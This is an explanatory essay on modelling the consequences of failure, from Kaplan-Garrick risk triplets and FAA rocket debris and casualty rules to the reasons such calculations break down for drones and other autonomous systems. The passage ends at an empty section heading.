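# Modelling the consequences of failure in autonomous systems with many possible actions

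## What a model of failure consequences contains

A failure-consequence model calculates the harm that a system could do once it has stopped behaving as its operator intended. Engineers have spent decades building such models for nuclear reactors and rockets. Delivery drones, self-driving cars, crewless ships and software agents (programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) are harder to model because they can go on choosing actions after they have failed.

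If a rocket's engine stops two minutes after lift-off, gravity, air resistance and wind determine the rest of its flight, so an engineer who knows its position and velocity at that moment can estimate where it will come down. The same measurements are little help in predicting the path of a delivery drone whose navigation software has its position wrong by two kilometres. The drone's motors still work and its battery is almost full, so it keeps flying towards the wrong place, steering around buildings on the way. Where it will be five minutes later depends on every turn the software makes in that time.

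*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the defence think tank Center for a New American Security, defines failure as occurring when a system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. By this definition, the drone has failed even though no part of it has broken. Bugs, hacking, changed surroundings, operator mistakes and burnt-out motors can all cause such failures. The drawback of this wide definition is that an intention is harder to write down than a parts list, but a definition that required a broken part would exclude the drone from the model.

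### Three questions

The usual framework for such a calculation comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

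For the rocket, one entry in the list might be that the engine stops at 120 seconds, which happens in one flight in 200 and drops debris in the sea without hurting anyone.

Many people shorten the list to a product, defining risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives this version. Kaplan and Garrick objected that a product can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of reaching or exceeding it. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives the points on the curve. On logarithmic axes, the curve levels off at low damage at the probability of any damage at all, and drops as damage approaches the maximum possible. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes risk in this way, as a probability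 distribution over outcomes.

Finding the scenarios is the hard part. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) describes the planned operation as a path through the system's state space, the set of all conditions (position, speed, fuel and so on) the system can be in. Every failure scenario leaves that path at some initiating event, then branches into a tree of further scenarios depending on what happens next. The tree for a rocket without thrust has fairly few branches, which depend on whether the rocket breaks up and which way the wind blows. The drone's tree branches again at each choice the software makes.

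Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that any such list is finite while the possible scenarios are infinite, so it leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding one more line, "other", and estimating its likelihood with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability using evidence. The evidence here is that no unlisted scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far. This is a fair way to estimate how likely the unlisted scenarios are, but it helps much less in estimating how bad they would be. The extra line also needs a damage figure, and a clean record carries almost no information about the severity of an event that nobody has imagined. A rocket's mass, speed and remaining fuel put some limit on that figure, but modellers have to find the limit another way for a system that can go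 on acting.

### Probability and conditional consequence

Engineers often treat the likelihood of failure and the resulting damage separately. Scharre defines the probability of failure as the likelihood that a system departs from its operator's intentions in a particular environment, and the consequence of failure as the damage it could then do before the operator corrects it or it stops. Kaplan and Garrick call the list without its probabilities the hazard. The *conditional consequence* of a failure is the expected or possible harm once the failure has happened, however unlikely the failure was beforehand.

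The separation is useful because an analyst may know much more about one half than the other. In 2019, 47 specialists in ships, cars, aircraft and other autonomous systems met at a workshop in Trondheim. According to Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019), in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, the group that discussed methods thought the likelihood of events was the most challenging part of the analysis. The group was less worried about consequences, which it expected to be mostly the same as for non-autonomous systems. That seems right for a single impact, since a collision at sea does the same damage whether a captain or a computer set the course. It is less convincing for a machine that carries on afterwards, because the harm also depends on how long the fault runs. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before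 a human can step in.

### Four ways to state a consequence

After listing the outcomes, an analyst has to decide how to summarise them. The table shows 100,000 operations of each of two invented systems.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Failure, nobody hurt | 900 | 97 |
| Failure, 4 people hurt | 100 | 0 |
| Failure, 10 people hurt | 0 | 2 |
| Failure, 60 people hurt | 0 | 1 |

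The *average* is the total harm divided by the number of operations. System A hurts 400 people in all, or 0.004 per operation, and System B hurts 80, or 0.0008 per operation, so A is five times worse on this measure.

The *conditional average* divides the same totals by the number of failures only. That gives 400/1,000 = 0.4 for A and 80/100 = 0.8 for B, so B is twice as bad by this measure. American launch rules (eCFR) limit a figure of this kind, called conditional expected casualties.

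A *high quantile* is the level of harm that only a small, chosen share of outcomes exceeds. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) defines it, for a random cost Z and a share α, as the smallest z for which P[Z > z] ≤ α. If we count only failures and set α at 5 per cent, A's quantile is 4, because 10 per cent of its failures hurt somebody. Only 3 per cent of B's failures do, so its quantile is 0 and A is again worse than B.

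The *worst case* is the largest harm on the list, which is 4 for A and 60 for B.

The ranking reverses at every step. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the two risk curves cross, because A is more likely to hurt at least one person and B is more likely to hurt at least ten. They thought it was hard to say which of two such designs is riskier. An analyst can force a ranking by reducing each curve to a single number, but they thought this loses a great deal of information.

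Each number also has a weakness. The average gives little weight to rare crashes, and Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be content to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. The worst case is too cautious, since a car with the goal of never crashing would stay parked. The quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are, so if B's worst outcome rose from 60 people to 6,000, its quantile would still be 0.

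Adding the quantiles of separate systems can also understate their combined risk. Majumdar and Pavone hold that a sensible measure should never rate two robots together as riskier than the sum of the two apart, but quantiles can break this rule. If two B systems fail independently on the same day, the chance that somebody gets hurt is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent line, so the quantile for the pair is 10, while an operator who checked the drones one by one would find a quantile of 0 for each. Conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst α share of outcomes, avoids this problem. For the worst 5 per cent of failures, it is 4 for A and (60 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/5 = 16 for B. Despite the similar name, it differs from the conditional average, which covers all failures and was only 0.8 for B.

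The measures differ in what an analyst must know to use them. The average requires the probability of failure. The conditional average and the quantile of failures don't, but they require the probability of each outcome after a failure. The worst case requires no probabilities, only some assurance that nothing worse can happen. When the probabilities are in doubt, the worst case may be the only measure an analyst can defend, even though it is the crudest.

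### Random variation and ignorance

The counts in the table are exact because they are invented. In practice, an analyst may be unsure of an entry because conditions vary randomly from one operation to the next, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty, or because she does not know the right model, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. For someone planning next month's drone flights, uncertainty about the gusts on the day is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the navigation software would reject a false satellite signal is epistemic, since a test could settle it.

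Almost any practical estimate involves both kinds of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited records, so their estimates of that randomness can be improved. The United States nuclear regulator, the NRC, divides uncertainty from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. For the drone, parameter uncertainty might concern how often the receiver loses its signal. Model uncertainty might concern whether the simulator reproduces what the software does when two sensors disagree. Completeness uncertainty concerns scenarios missing from the list. More flights will reduce parameter uncertainty fairly quickly, but they will reveal a missing scenario only if it occurs during one of them.

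The methods group at Trondheim described software failures as deterministic. They occur when the program meets circumstances its designers did not predict, or when a programmer has made a mistake. The group concluded that past performance is no guide to the future and that analysts cannot formulate an expected frequency. Under Kaplan and Garrick's definitions, analysts could still assign a probability. They use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, and they hold that a lack of data is exactly when one has to use probability.

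Both positions are partly right. A fixed program in a fixed setting does have a failure frequency, because the circumstances that trigger a bug can turn up at random, although an update or a move to a new city may change that frequency. An analyst can always state a degree of belief, but it may be so broad that any average she computes from it is of little use.

### Autonomy and decision space

Ramos and colleagues define autonomy as a system's ability to make independent decisions and adapt to new circumstances without further input from operators. They contrast it with automation, the reproduction of an action without any choice by the machine. For a consequence model the practical question is which decisions the machine makes without approval. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements:

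- A *semi-autonomous* system performs a task, then stops and waits for a human to approve the next step.
- A *supervised autonomous* system carries on unless a human halts it.
- A *fully autonomous* system runs without any human able to watch it and step in.

The same machine can be fully autonomous at some times and supervised at others. A household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, unless she can check and change it from her phone, in which case it is supervised.

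Autonomy by itself is a poor measure of danger. A toaster browns bread without supervision, but it can do very little else because its *decision space* is small. A system's decision space is the set of action sequences open to it from a given state, given its means of acting, its permissions and the time it has. A rocket with neither thrust nor steering has a single sequence, which is to do nothing. A drone that picks one of five manoeuvres every second has 5¹⁰ sequences for the next ten seconds, close to ten million. Many of these end in similar states (Kaplan noted that branches of different scenario trees can share an end state), so the count exaggerates the variety of harm. An operator can shrink the decision space without knowing which sequence the software would have chosen. A smaller battery, a ban on flying over schools or an automatic landing after lost contact each removes sequences,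 provided the limit still works after the failure.

### Prediction and bound

A consequence model can yield a prediction or a bound. A prediction gives the likely outcomes and their probabilities, such as the stretch of sea where the rocket will most probably come down. A bound only excludes some outcomes. If the lost drone has twelve minutes of battery left and can fly at no more than 15 metres per second, then in still air it cannot end up more than 10.8 kilometres away. This bound covers every sequence in the decision space, including those that nobody imagined, so it meets the objection about incomplete lists, which a longer list could not do. But the circle covers about 366 square kilometres, and the bound does not show which street in it is at risk.

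A bound is also reliable only if its assumptions hold. A steady tailwind of 5 metres per second extends the limit to 14.4 kilometres, so a household just beyond the original limit was less safe than the calculation implied.

According to Scharre, a complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, so it is a misunderstanding to call it unpredictable. The problem is that its operators cannot verify its behaviour under all conditions. They may have good predictions but no bound they can trust. For example, a drone's record of 50,000 uneventful deliveries supports a confident forecast of tomorrow's delivery, but it doesn't establish where the drone could go if its position estimate is wrong.

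## How the consequences of a rocket failure are calculated

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and re-entries. Before a launch, the operator has to calculate how much harm the flight could do to the public. The requirements are in Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which merged four older rules. In March the FAA (2026) announced that it would now issue all launch and re-entry licenses under Part 450. The agency also publishes advisory circulars describing methods it accepts. The circulars are not binding, but an operator who uses a different method has to justify it.

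### From the failure to the ground

In the FAA's *High Fidelity Flight Safety Analysis* (2021), the analyst starts with the failing rocket, then works out what debris it produces, how the debris falls, where it lands and whom it hurts.

The analyst first simulates the failure until the rocket breaks up, hits the ground whole, or has only gravity and the air acting on it. She then records the time, position, velocity and type of break-up at that moment, with a probability for each possible outcome. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) uses the term "breakup state vector" for this record.

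The analyst next lists the debris. An explosion produces different pieces from a structural failure and also throws them outwards. Tracking every piece separately would be wasteful, so the analyst puts pieces that will fall in much the same way into one debris group.

How a piece falls depends mainly on its *ballistic coefficient*, which compares its mass with the drag it meets:

β = m / (C_D A)

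Here m is the mass, A the area facing the airflow and C_D the drag coefficient, a number that depends on shape. If **v** is the velocity of the piece, **w** the wind, ρ the density of the air and **g** the acceleration due to gravity, the piece accelerates at

**a** = **g** − ρ |**v** − **w**| (**v** − **w**) / 2β

A computer applies this equation in short time steps until the piece reaches the ground. When β is low, the air slows the piece quickly and the wind carries it a long way.

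A 2-kilogram panel and a 500-kilogram engine part, each with an area of half a square metre and a drag coefficient of 1, have ballistic coefficients (β) of 4 and 1,000 kilograms per square metre. Near the ground, each settles at the speed where drag balances weight, √(2βg/ρ), which is about 8 metres per second for the panel and 127 for the engine part. The panel takes about two minutes to fall the last kilometre, and a wind of 10 metres per second moves it 1.25 kilometres sideways in that time. The engine part takes 8 seconds and drifts 80 metres at most.

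Nobody knows the wind, drag or velocity at break-up exactly, so the analyst calculates the fall repeatedly with different values and gets a cloud of landing points for each debris group. An *impact distribution* describes this cloud by giving the probability of landing in any particular place. It may be a two-dimensional bell curve, a skewed version of one, or a grid with the landing points counted in each cell.

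### From the ground to the casualties

Each piece of debris has a *casualty area*, the area around its landing point within which a person would become a casualty. The FAA counts deaths and injuries of level 3 ("serious") or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale as casualties. The casualty area can be larger than the piece because debris bounces, splatters and starts fires. Roofs also change the casualty area, and the FAA has separate curves for light metal, wood, composite and reinforced concrete roofs.

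The last input is a map of where people are, divided into population centres. The conditional expected casualties for a failure are then a sum over debris groups *i* and population centres *j*:

E[C | failure] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Nᵢ Pᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ nⱼ

Nᵢ is the number of fragments in the group, Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a given fragment lands in the population centre, nⱼ is the number of people there, and qᵢⱼ is the probability that a fragment landing there injures a given person. If the people are spread evenly over an area Sⱼ and each fragment has a casualty area Aᵢ, then qᵢⱼ = Aᵢ/Sⱼ. Each term is then the expected number of fragments landing in the centre, times the casualty area, times the population density.

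The FAA describes its version of this formula as notional. The formula leaves out harm that spreads from one population centre to the next, and it does not account for two fragments hitting the same person.

Expected casualties bring the probability of failure back in. If failure *k* has probability pₖ, the figure for the whole operation is

E_C = Σₖ pₖ E[C | failure k]

Suppose a failing rocket always drops its debris on farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, and the debris has a total casualty area of 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres. The conditional expected casualties are 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01, or one person hurt per hundred failures. If the rocket fails on one flight in 200, the expected casualties are 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or one person hurt per 20,000 launches.

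eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, gives limits for both figures in § 450.101. In the text of 13 August 2026 they stand as follows:

| Measure | Worked example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties per launch | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Conditional expected casualties | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The launch reaches half of the first limit and exceeds the second by a factor of ten. A low average is therefore not enough, although the operator can still launch by complying in one of two other ways.

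The first limit covers the public on the ground and at sea, from lift-off to orbit. People working at neighbouring launch sites have a separate limit of 0.0002. No individual member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of injury per launch, and operators must set up hazard areas that keep an aircraft's chance of meeting dangerous debris below one in a million.

All these limits apply to one operation at a time, so the total risk they permit grows with the number of operations. The White House wants at least 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, according to CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX*. If every operation were exactly at the limit, 1,000 a year would hurt one person every ten years on average. The FAA expects 10,000 a year by 2035, which would hurt an average of one person a year.

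### Why the FAA limits conditional casualties

The FAA uses a conditional measure so that the result does not depend on the vehicle's probability of failure. If the operator in the example claimed one failure in 2,000 flights instead of one in 200, the expected casualties would fall to 0.000005, but the conditional figure would still be 0.01 because a crash would be just as harmful. This matters most for a new rocket, whose failure probability is hard to estimate from a few flights. Even a rocket that fails once in 15 flights has an even chance of completing its first ten without a failure.

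According to the *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), the FAA introduced the measure in 2020 as a numerical test of when a rocket could fly without a flight safety system, the equipment that ends a flight that has gone wrong. An operator whose figure is no higher than 0.001 does not need a flight safety system to protect against high-consequence events. Between 0.001 and 0.01, an operator who relies on flight abort needs one, and above 0.01 the system has to meet a stricter standard. The rocket in the example is at the very top of the middle band.

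For comparison, the FAA looked at 12,644 fatal accidents of small American aircraft between 1982 and 2019. Somebody on the ground died in 117 of them, and the average was about 0.01 ground deaths per fatal accident. The limit for rockets is a tenth of that, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The FAA estimates that aircraft accidents cause about three times as many casualties on the ground as deaths, so the rocket limit is about a thirtieth of the aircraft average when both are measured in casualties.

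An operator must meet the conditional limit separately for each foreseeable failure mode and each significant period of flight, because averaging over a long flight could obscure a short period of high risk. Suppose the rocket in the example flies for 500 seconds, is equally likely to fail at any time, and threatens the farmland only if it fails during one ten-second period. Its conditional figure for the whole flight is 0.01 × 10/500 = 0.0002, which is well within the limit, but the figure for those ten seconds is still 0.01. The FAA therefore recommends intervals of one second or less.

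Short intervals require a lot of simulation, because the FAA recommends at least 300 simulated failures per failure mode and interval. The operator can stop there if fewer than 0.3 per cent of them give a figure above a hundredth of the limit. This test may miss rare, severe outcomes. If one failure in 1,000 dropped debris on a town and hurt five people, that outcome alone would add 0.005 to the conditional figure, five times the limit. Yet 300 random runs would have a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing it. The real chance is smaller, because each run gives a spread of landing points, so a near miss on the town would usually show up in the results too. Operators may also pool runs from neighbouring intervals. Still, the FAA acknowledges that a few large values sometimes dominate the result.

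Conditional expected casualties are still an average, so a figure of 0.01 could come from one failure in 10,000 that hurts a hundred people. This is a drawback in a measure meant to guard against catastrophes. The FAA will consider a fuller alternative, the risk profile, which is the curve Kaplan and Garrick preferred, drawn for numbers of casualties. The area under the curve equals the expected casualties, but producing the curve can take much more work than calculating the average alone.

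### Three ways to satisfy the high-consequence rule

Section 450.101(c) requires operators to protect against high-consequence events in uncontrolled areas during every phase of flight. An area is uncontrolled if neither the operator nor anyone working with it by agreement controls who is present. The operator can meet the requirement by using flight abort, showing that conditional expected casualties stay at or below 0.001, or demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough.

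The reliability option takes the probability of failure into account again, but only when there is a long record to base it on. The FAA uses aircraft as its standard. Small aircraft have about eight fatal accidents per million flights, each killing about 0.01 people on the ground on average. Airliners have 0.8 per million, each killing about one person on the ground. The FAA draws a straight line between these two points on logarithmic axes, so a vehicle that could do more damage has to be more reliable.

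The rocket in the example, at 0.01, would have to match the small aircraft's failure probability of 0.000008 per flight. Showing this with 50 per cent confidence would take about 87,000 flights without a failure, the *n* for which (1 − 0.000008)ⁿ = 0.5. By March 2026 the FAA had licensed a little over 900 launches and 54 re-entries across all vehicles, as the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee noted. For now the FAA expects this option to work only for the part of a flight in which an aircraft carries the rocket.

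The same committee, made up of industry and government members, objected that none of the three options suits a returning spacecraft. A capsule or winged vehicle may have to cross inhabited land to reach its landing site. It can then exceed 0.001 however reliable it is, because reliability is not part of the measure. Flight abort would not help either, because most of the risk comes after the engines have finished firing, and blowing up the vehicle would scatter debris over the people below. The committee asked for an immediate waiver for re-entry vehicles and, in the longer run, a rule requiring such events to be "extremely remote".

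The committee is right that an operator cannot make a capsule safer by adding a device that destroys it. But its proposed standard would make approval depend again on the probability of failure, which the FAA had tried to leave out. With only 54 licensed re-entries on record, an operator would have to support a claim of "extremely remote" largely with engineering analysis.

### How flight abort simplifies the calculation

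To use flight abort, an operator sets *flight safety limits* in advance. These limits, such as a line on the map or a range of headings, define when the flight must end. If valid tracking data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, the flight safety system shuts down the engines or breaks the vehicle apart. The system is a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that overrides the main one.

A rocket with a jammed engine nozzle might fly under power for minutes if there were no abort, and the analyst would have to work out where every possible path led. An abort makes the rocket start falling shortly after it crosses a limit, so the analyst needs only the positions and velocities it could have when the fall begins. She can then apply the ordinary debris calculation to each.

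The limits have to allow for delay. If a rocket is moving at 2 kilometres per second and three seconds pass between the violation and the shutdown, it travels another 6 kilometres under power, and the debris then flies further. The operator has to place the limit far enough back to allow for both distances. The rules also forbid limits that would cause an abort to raise the total risk to the public, for example by breaking up a rocket over a city when it could have continued out to sea.

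Flight abort can replace the conditional calculation. Under § 450.108, an operator whose flight safety system meets the stricter standard may set limits that keep all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas. The FAA then does not require a conditional casualty figure to justify the limits. This approach, called containment, bounds the consequences without predicting them, because the debris does not reach the public whichever way the rocket turns.

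The bound holds only if the abort works, so the FAA requires the risk analysis to cover a failure of the flight safety system as well. If the system failed once in a thousand times it was needed, the long powered paths would stay in the calculation with a thousandth of their former weight. When an operator is testing whether the vehicle needs a flight safety system, the FAA wants the operator to calculate the conditional figure without any abort, so that it reflects only the failure and the vehicle's response.

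### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, an executive order directed the Transportation Secretary to streamline launch licensing, and in October 2026 the FAA published five proposals for doing so. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*, one proposal covers rockets that lack the energy to leave a cleared area. Their operators could calculate that area from the rocket's energy alone, without the flight hazard area analysis that the FAA now requires.

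Three more proposals followed on 5 November. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that one would let operators switch flight abort off and on during certain phases of a mission. Another would clarify the thresholds for an abort. The third would let operators account for break-up when estimating whether an uncontrolled re-entry could hurt several people. Comments on these proposals close on 9 December, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the FAA plans a wider overhaul in 2027.

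As these accounts describe them, the proposals would not change the limits of 0.0001 and 0.001. They could still affect an operator's result, since the modelled damage may be lower for a re-entering stage that breaks up than for one that arrives whole. The FAA has gone further on aircraft by dropping a rolling limit on the risk to them from space debris, as Head (2026) reported in October in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*.

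The FAA also suggested to its Aerospace Rulemaking Committee that the whole industry could have an annual risk budget, with each mission's share depending on what the vehicle can carry. This would account for growth in traffic, which per-launch limits do not, but the committee did not agree unanimously on any approach.

### Thrust, lift and explosions

The debris calculation is simplest when the engines are off and the pieces are inert and tumbling. Real failures can differ from this in several ways.

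A rocket's engines may keep firing after a failure. The FAA's list of failure modes includes an engine that does not shut off on time and a loss of control over the direction the rocket points. In the second case, the rocket may swing off course or tumble under power, which engineers call a malfunction turn. Even a short turn moves the landing point a long way. If an engine pushes a rocket sideways at 20 metres per second squared for ten seconds, the rocket gains 200 metres per second of sideways speed and is one kilometre off course when the thrust ends. If it then coasts for 300 seconds above most of the atmosphere, it drifts a further 60 kilometres. The analyst does not know which way the rocket will turn, so she picks the plane of the turn at random in each simulation. This spreads the landing points over a wide area, so she needs many more runs for some of them to fall on the towns inside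 it.

Lift causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. It pushes a tumbling panel one way and then another, so the pushes largely cancel out, but a piece that settles into a steady attitude can glide. In a steady glide, the horizontal distance equals the height lost multiplied by the ratio of lift to drag, so a piece with a ratio of 0.5 covers 10 kilometres while it descends 20. The ballistic coefficient does not account for lift. The FAA treats uncertain lift and directed lift separately, and also covers thrust left over in the engines after a failure.

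Explosions make the casualty area uncertain. A tank that lands with propellant inside may burn or detonate, and the force of the blast (its yield) depends on the propellant, the impact speed and the ground. The FAA has separate yield curves for liquid propellant on hard surfaces and solid propellant on sand. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. If an analyst underestimates the yield by a factor of eight, the true radius is twice her estimate and the true area is four times her estimate. If the 500 square metres in the worked example came entirely from blast, correcting this error would raise the conditional expected casualties from 0.01 to 0.04. A blast too weak to knock down a wall can still break windows and injure the people behind them.

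These errors can easily change a result by more than the gap between that result and the limit. Engineers can reduce them by dropping tanks on test sites, measuring the drag of real fragments and comparing the model with past accidents, so most of this uncertainty is epistemic.

### What keeps the problem manageable

The FAA names eleven common failure modes for launch and re-entry vehicles, from loss of thrust to premature stage separation. Operators have to add any other mode that a methodical study of the vehicle finds, however improbable. Many faults lead to the same few outcomes. A broken pump and a blocked fuel line both leave a rocket without thrust, so the analyst can use one set of simulations for both.

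The physics after a failure is also well known. Gravity and drag act on a fragment the same way whatever caused the break-up, so engineers can study them in tests that don't involve rocket failures.

Most importantly, where debris falls does not depend on what is underneath it. The analyst can therefore calculate the impact distribution before consulting the population map, and the formula can multiply the probability of debris landing in a town by the number of people there. If a festival doubles the number of people in the town, the analyst doubles nⱼ but does not change Pᵢⱼ.

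Guidance failure is the only mode on the FAA's list that does not fit this description well. The engines and steering may still work while the computer directs the rocket using a wrong position, like the lost drone that steers towards the wrong address. Modellers can handle this failure because the fuel lasts only minutes and a flight safety system can stop the rocket from steering.

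## Why the calculation breaks down for systems that choose their actions

The debris calculation works because a rocket without thrust or steering has nothing left to decide. An analyst who tries the same calculation on a delivery drone with the wrong position meets five difficulties:

1. The drone still has power after the failure and keeps acting.
2. The number of things it could do next multiplies with every decision.
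3. People and other machines react to it, so the analyst has to model them too.
4. Its errors may all point the same way instead of cancelling out.
5. It fails too rarely, and its software changes too often, for past records to show how its failures usually end.

These are the premises of an argument that nobody can calculate the conditional consequence of such a failure the way engineers do for a rocket. There is at least one good objection to each premise, and some premises apply to far fewer systems than others.

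### Acting after a failure

A drone with a wrong position estimate may keep flying under power until it lands. If it has twelve minutes of battery left and its software picks a manoeuvre every second, it will make 720 decisions after the failure before the battery runs out and a falling-body calculation could begin.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly says that a failed weapon system may keep functioning, but in a very altered way.

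Continued action can also prevent harm. Many drones climb to a preset height and fly back to their take-off point if they lose the radio link, which is much safer than falling on whatever is below. Scharre cites autopilots as automation that has made air travel safer. He expects autonomous systems to outperform people in many ordinary conditions but to fail badly in situations outside their programming, where a person might have adapted.

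A return function can send a drone to the wrong place. If a drone took off from a boat that has since moved, and nobody has updated the home position, it will fly back to open water. Suppose a drone without a return function falls straight down over a town when it loses contact, with a 1 per cent chance of hurting someone. With the function, 98 out of 100 drones that lose contact get home safely. The other two have a wrong home position and fly on until they hit something, each with a 10 per cent chance of hurting someone. The function cuts the average chance of injury after a loss of contact from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so it is well worth having, but a drone that flies on is ten times as dangerous as one that falls.

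The first premise is true of every autonomous system, because any of them can make a wrong decision while all its parts are working, but it is not true of every failure. A dead battery, for example, ends the drone's choices at once. The premise means that the consequences of a failure depend on decisions the system has not made yet, not that they will be worse.

### Ten options, twenty decisions

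*Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) contrasts autonomous systems with a supermarket conveyor belt, which is either running or stopped, depending on a single sensor. Engineers can consider what happens if each of the belt's moving parts breaks. As a system becomes more autonomous, the number of actions it can take and situations it can face grows so quickly that nobody can consider them all in advance.

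A system with *b* options at each of *d* decisions has bᵈ possible sequences of actions. Ten options at each of twenty decisions give 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that simulated a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to simulate them all, or about 32,000 years with one more decision.

Even the figure of ten options is a simplification. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, modern autonomous systems work out possible courses of action and then rank them, instead of choosing from a fixed list. An analyst may not be able to list the options at the first decision, let alone the twentieth.

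The number of possible cases multiplies again when the system's surroundings are included. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that a system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, opponents and teammates. Thirty conditions with two settings each are enough to produce a billion combinations. The guidebook acknowledges that other systems have this problem too. It is harder for autonomous ones because a human operator can notice an odd situation and adjust, while an autonomous system has to do this itself and testers have to check that it can.

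*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the US Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist, says that autonomy software has too many states and combinations of states for anyone to test each one. It also warns that it would be difficult to find the boundary conditions, the limits within which the software works as intended.

However, a large number of sequences can lead to a much smaller number of outcomes. A drone that makes twenty decisions above a street grid, each time flying one block north, south, east or west, has 4²⁰ possible routes, about 1.1 trillion, but they end at only 441 crossings. An analyst who only needs to know where the drone comes down can work with those crossings and ignore the routes.

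This shortcut works because the drone's final position does not show how it got there. Other actions leave permanent effects. A software agent that decides twenty times whether to delete a file, with a different file each time, can end in any of 2²⁰ (about a million) states, because each combination of missing files is a separate outcome. The shortcut would also fail for the drone if it dropped a parcel or clipped a power line on the way.

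A huge number of possible sequences does not rule out sampling either. If an analyst simulates 10,000 failures at random and 1 per cent of them cause harm, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is within 0.2 percentage points of 1 per cent. That margin is the same whether the simulations come from a thousand possible sequences or from 10²⁰, just as an opinion poll can represent millions of voters with a thousand interviews. IDA holds that the combinations are so numerous and varied that nobody can ever test even a representative sample, but their number alone does not justify this claim.

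The variety of possible action sequences better explains why the calculation breaks down. A pollster can draw names from a list of voters, but an analyst has to draw each sequence as often as the failed system would produce it. This requires a simulator that correctly reproduces the faulty software and its surroundings. Sampling also tends to miss rare outcomes, as it can for rockets.

The second premise therefore makes it impossible to check every sequence of actions for almost any system that makes repeated choices. This seriously hinders prediction only if the effects accumulate or nobody knows how likely the different sequences are.

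### Determinism and predictability

A program without any random element can follow only one sequence from a given starting state and set of inputs. It may therefore seem that the analyst could work out that sequence and ignore the rest of the 10²⁰.

This objection rests on confusing determinism with predictability. A system is *deterministic* if its present state and inputs fix what it does next, and *predictable* if somebody can find out in advance what it will do.

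Even a short program with no randomness can be hard to predict. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but 111 from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to find the number of steps is to run the program, and nobody has proved that it always stops.

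An analyst can run the drone's software in a simulator, but she also needs its inputs, which depend on future gusts, traffic and light, and on where the drone's earlier decisions have taken it. Small errors may also grow. If the gap between the simulated path and the real one doubles at every decision, a one-millimetre gap grows to about a kilometre after twenty decisions. To forecast forty decisions ahead as accurately as twenty, she would have to measure the starting conditions about a million times more precisely.

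In the talk *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, Reid, a scientist at Australia's defence research agency, argues that deterministic systems can be unpredictable and non-deterministic ones predictable. Coin tosses are random, for instance, yet 10,000 of them will give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95 per cent of the time. Reid also warns that a chaotic system can seem predictable for deceptively long periods. An operator who watched the system only during such a period would have good reason to trust a forecast that was about to fail.

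A repeatable failure can still be unexpected. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All eight failed at the same line, which suggests that the software responded consistently. Testing had not revealed this response, even though the date line's location was well known.

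Determinism is still useful after an accident, because engineers can feed the recorded inputs back into the software, reproduce the failure and check that a repair works. They cannot do this in advance for inputs that nobody has thought to try.

Autonomous systems are often predictable in normal conditions, as Scharre pointed out, but this helps more with everyday operation than with modelling failures. An analyst calculating a conditional consequence assumes that something has already gone wrong, so she often needs to know how the system behaves in conditions that nobody has verified.

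### How others react

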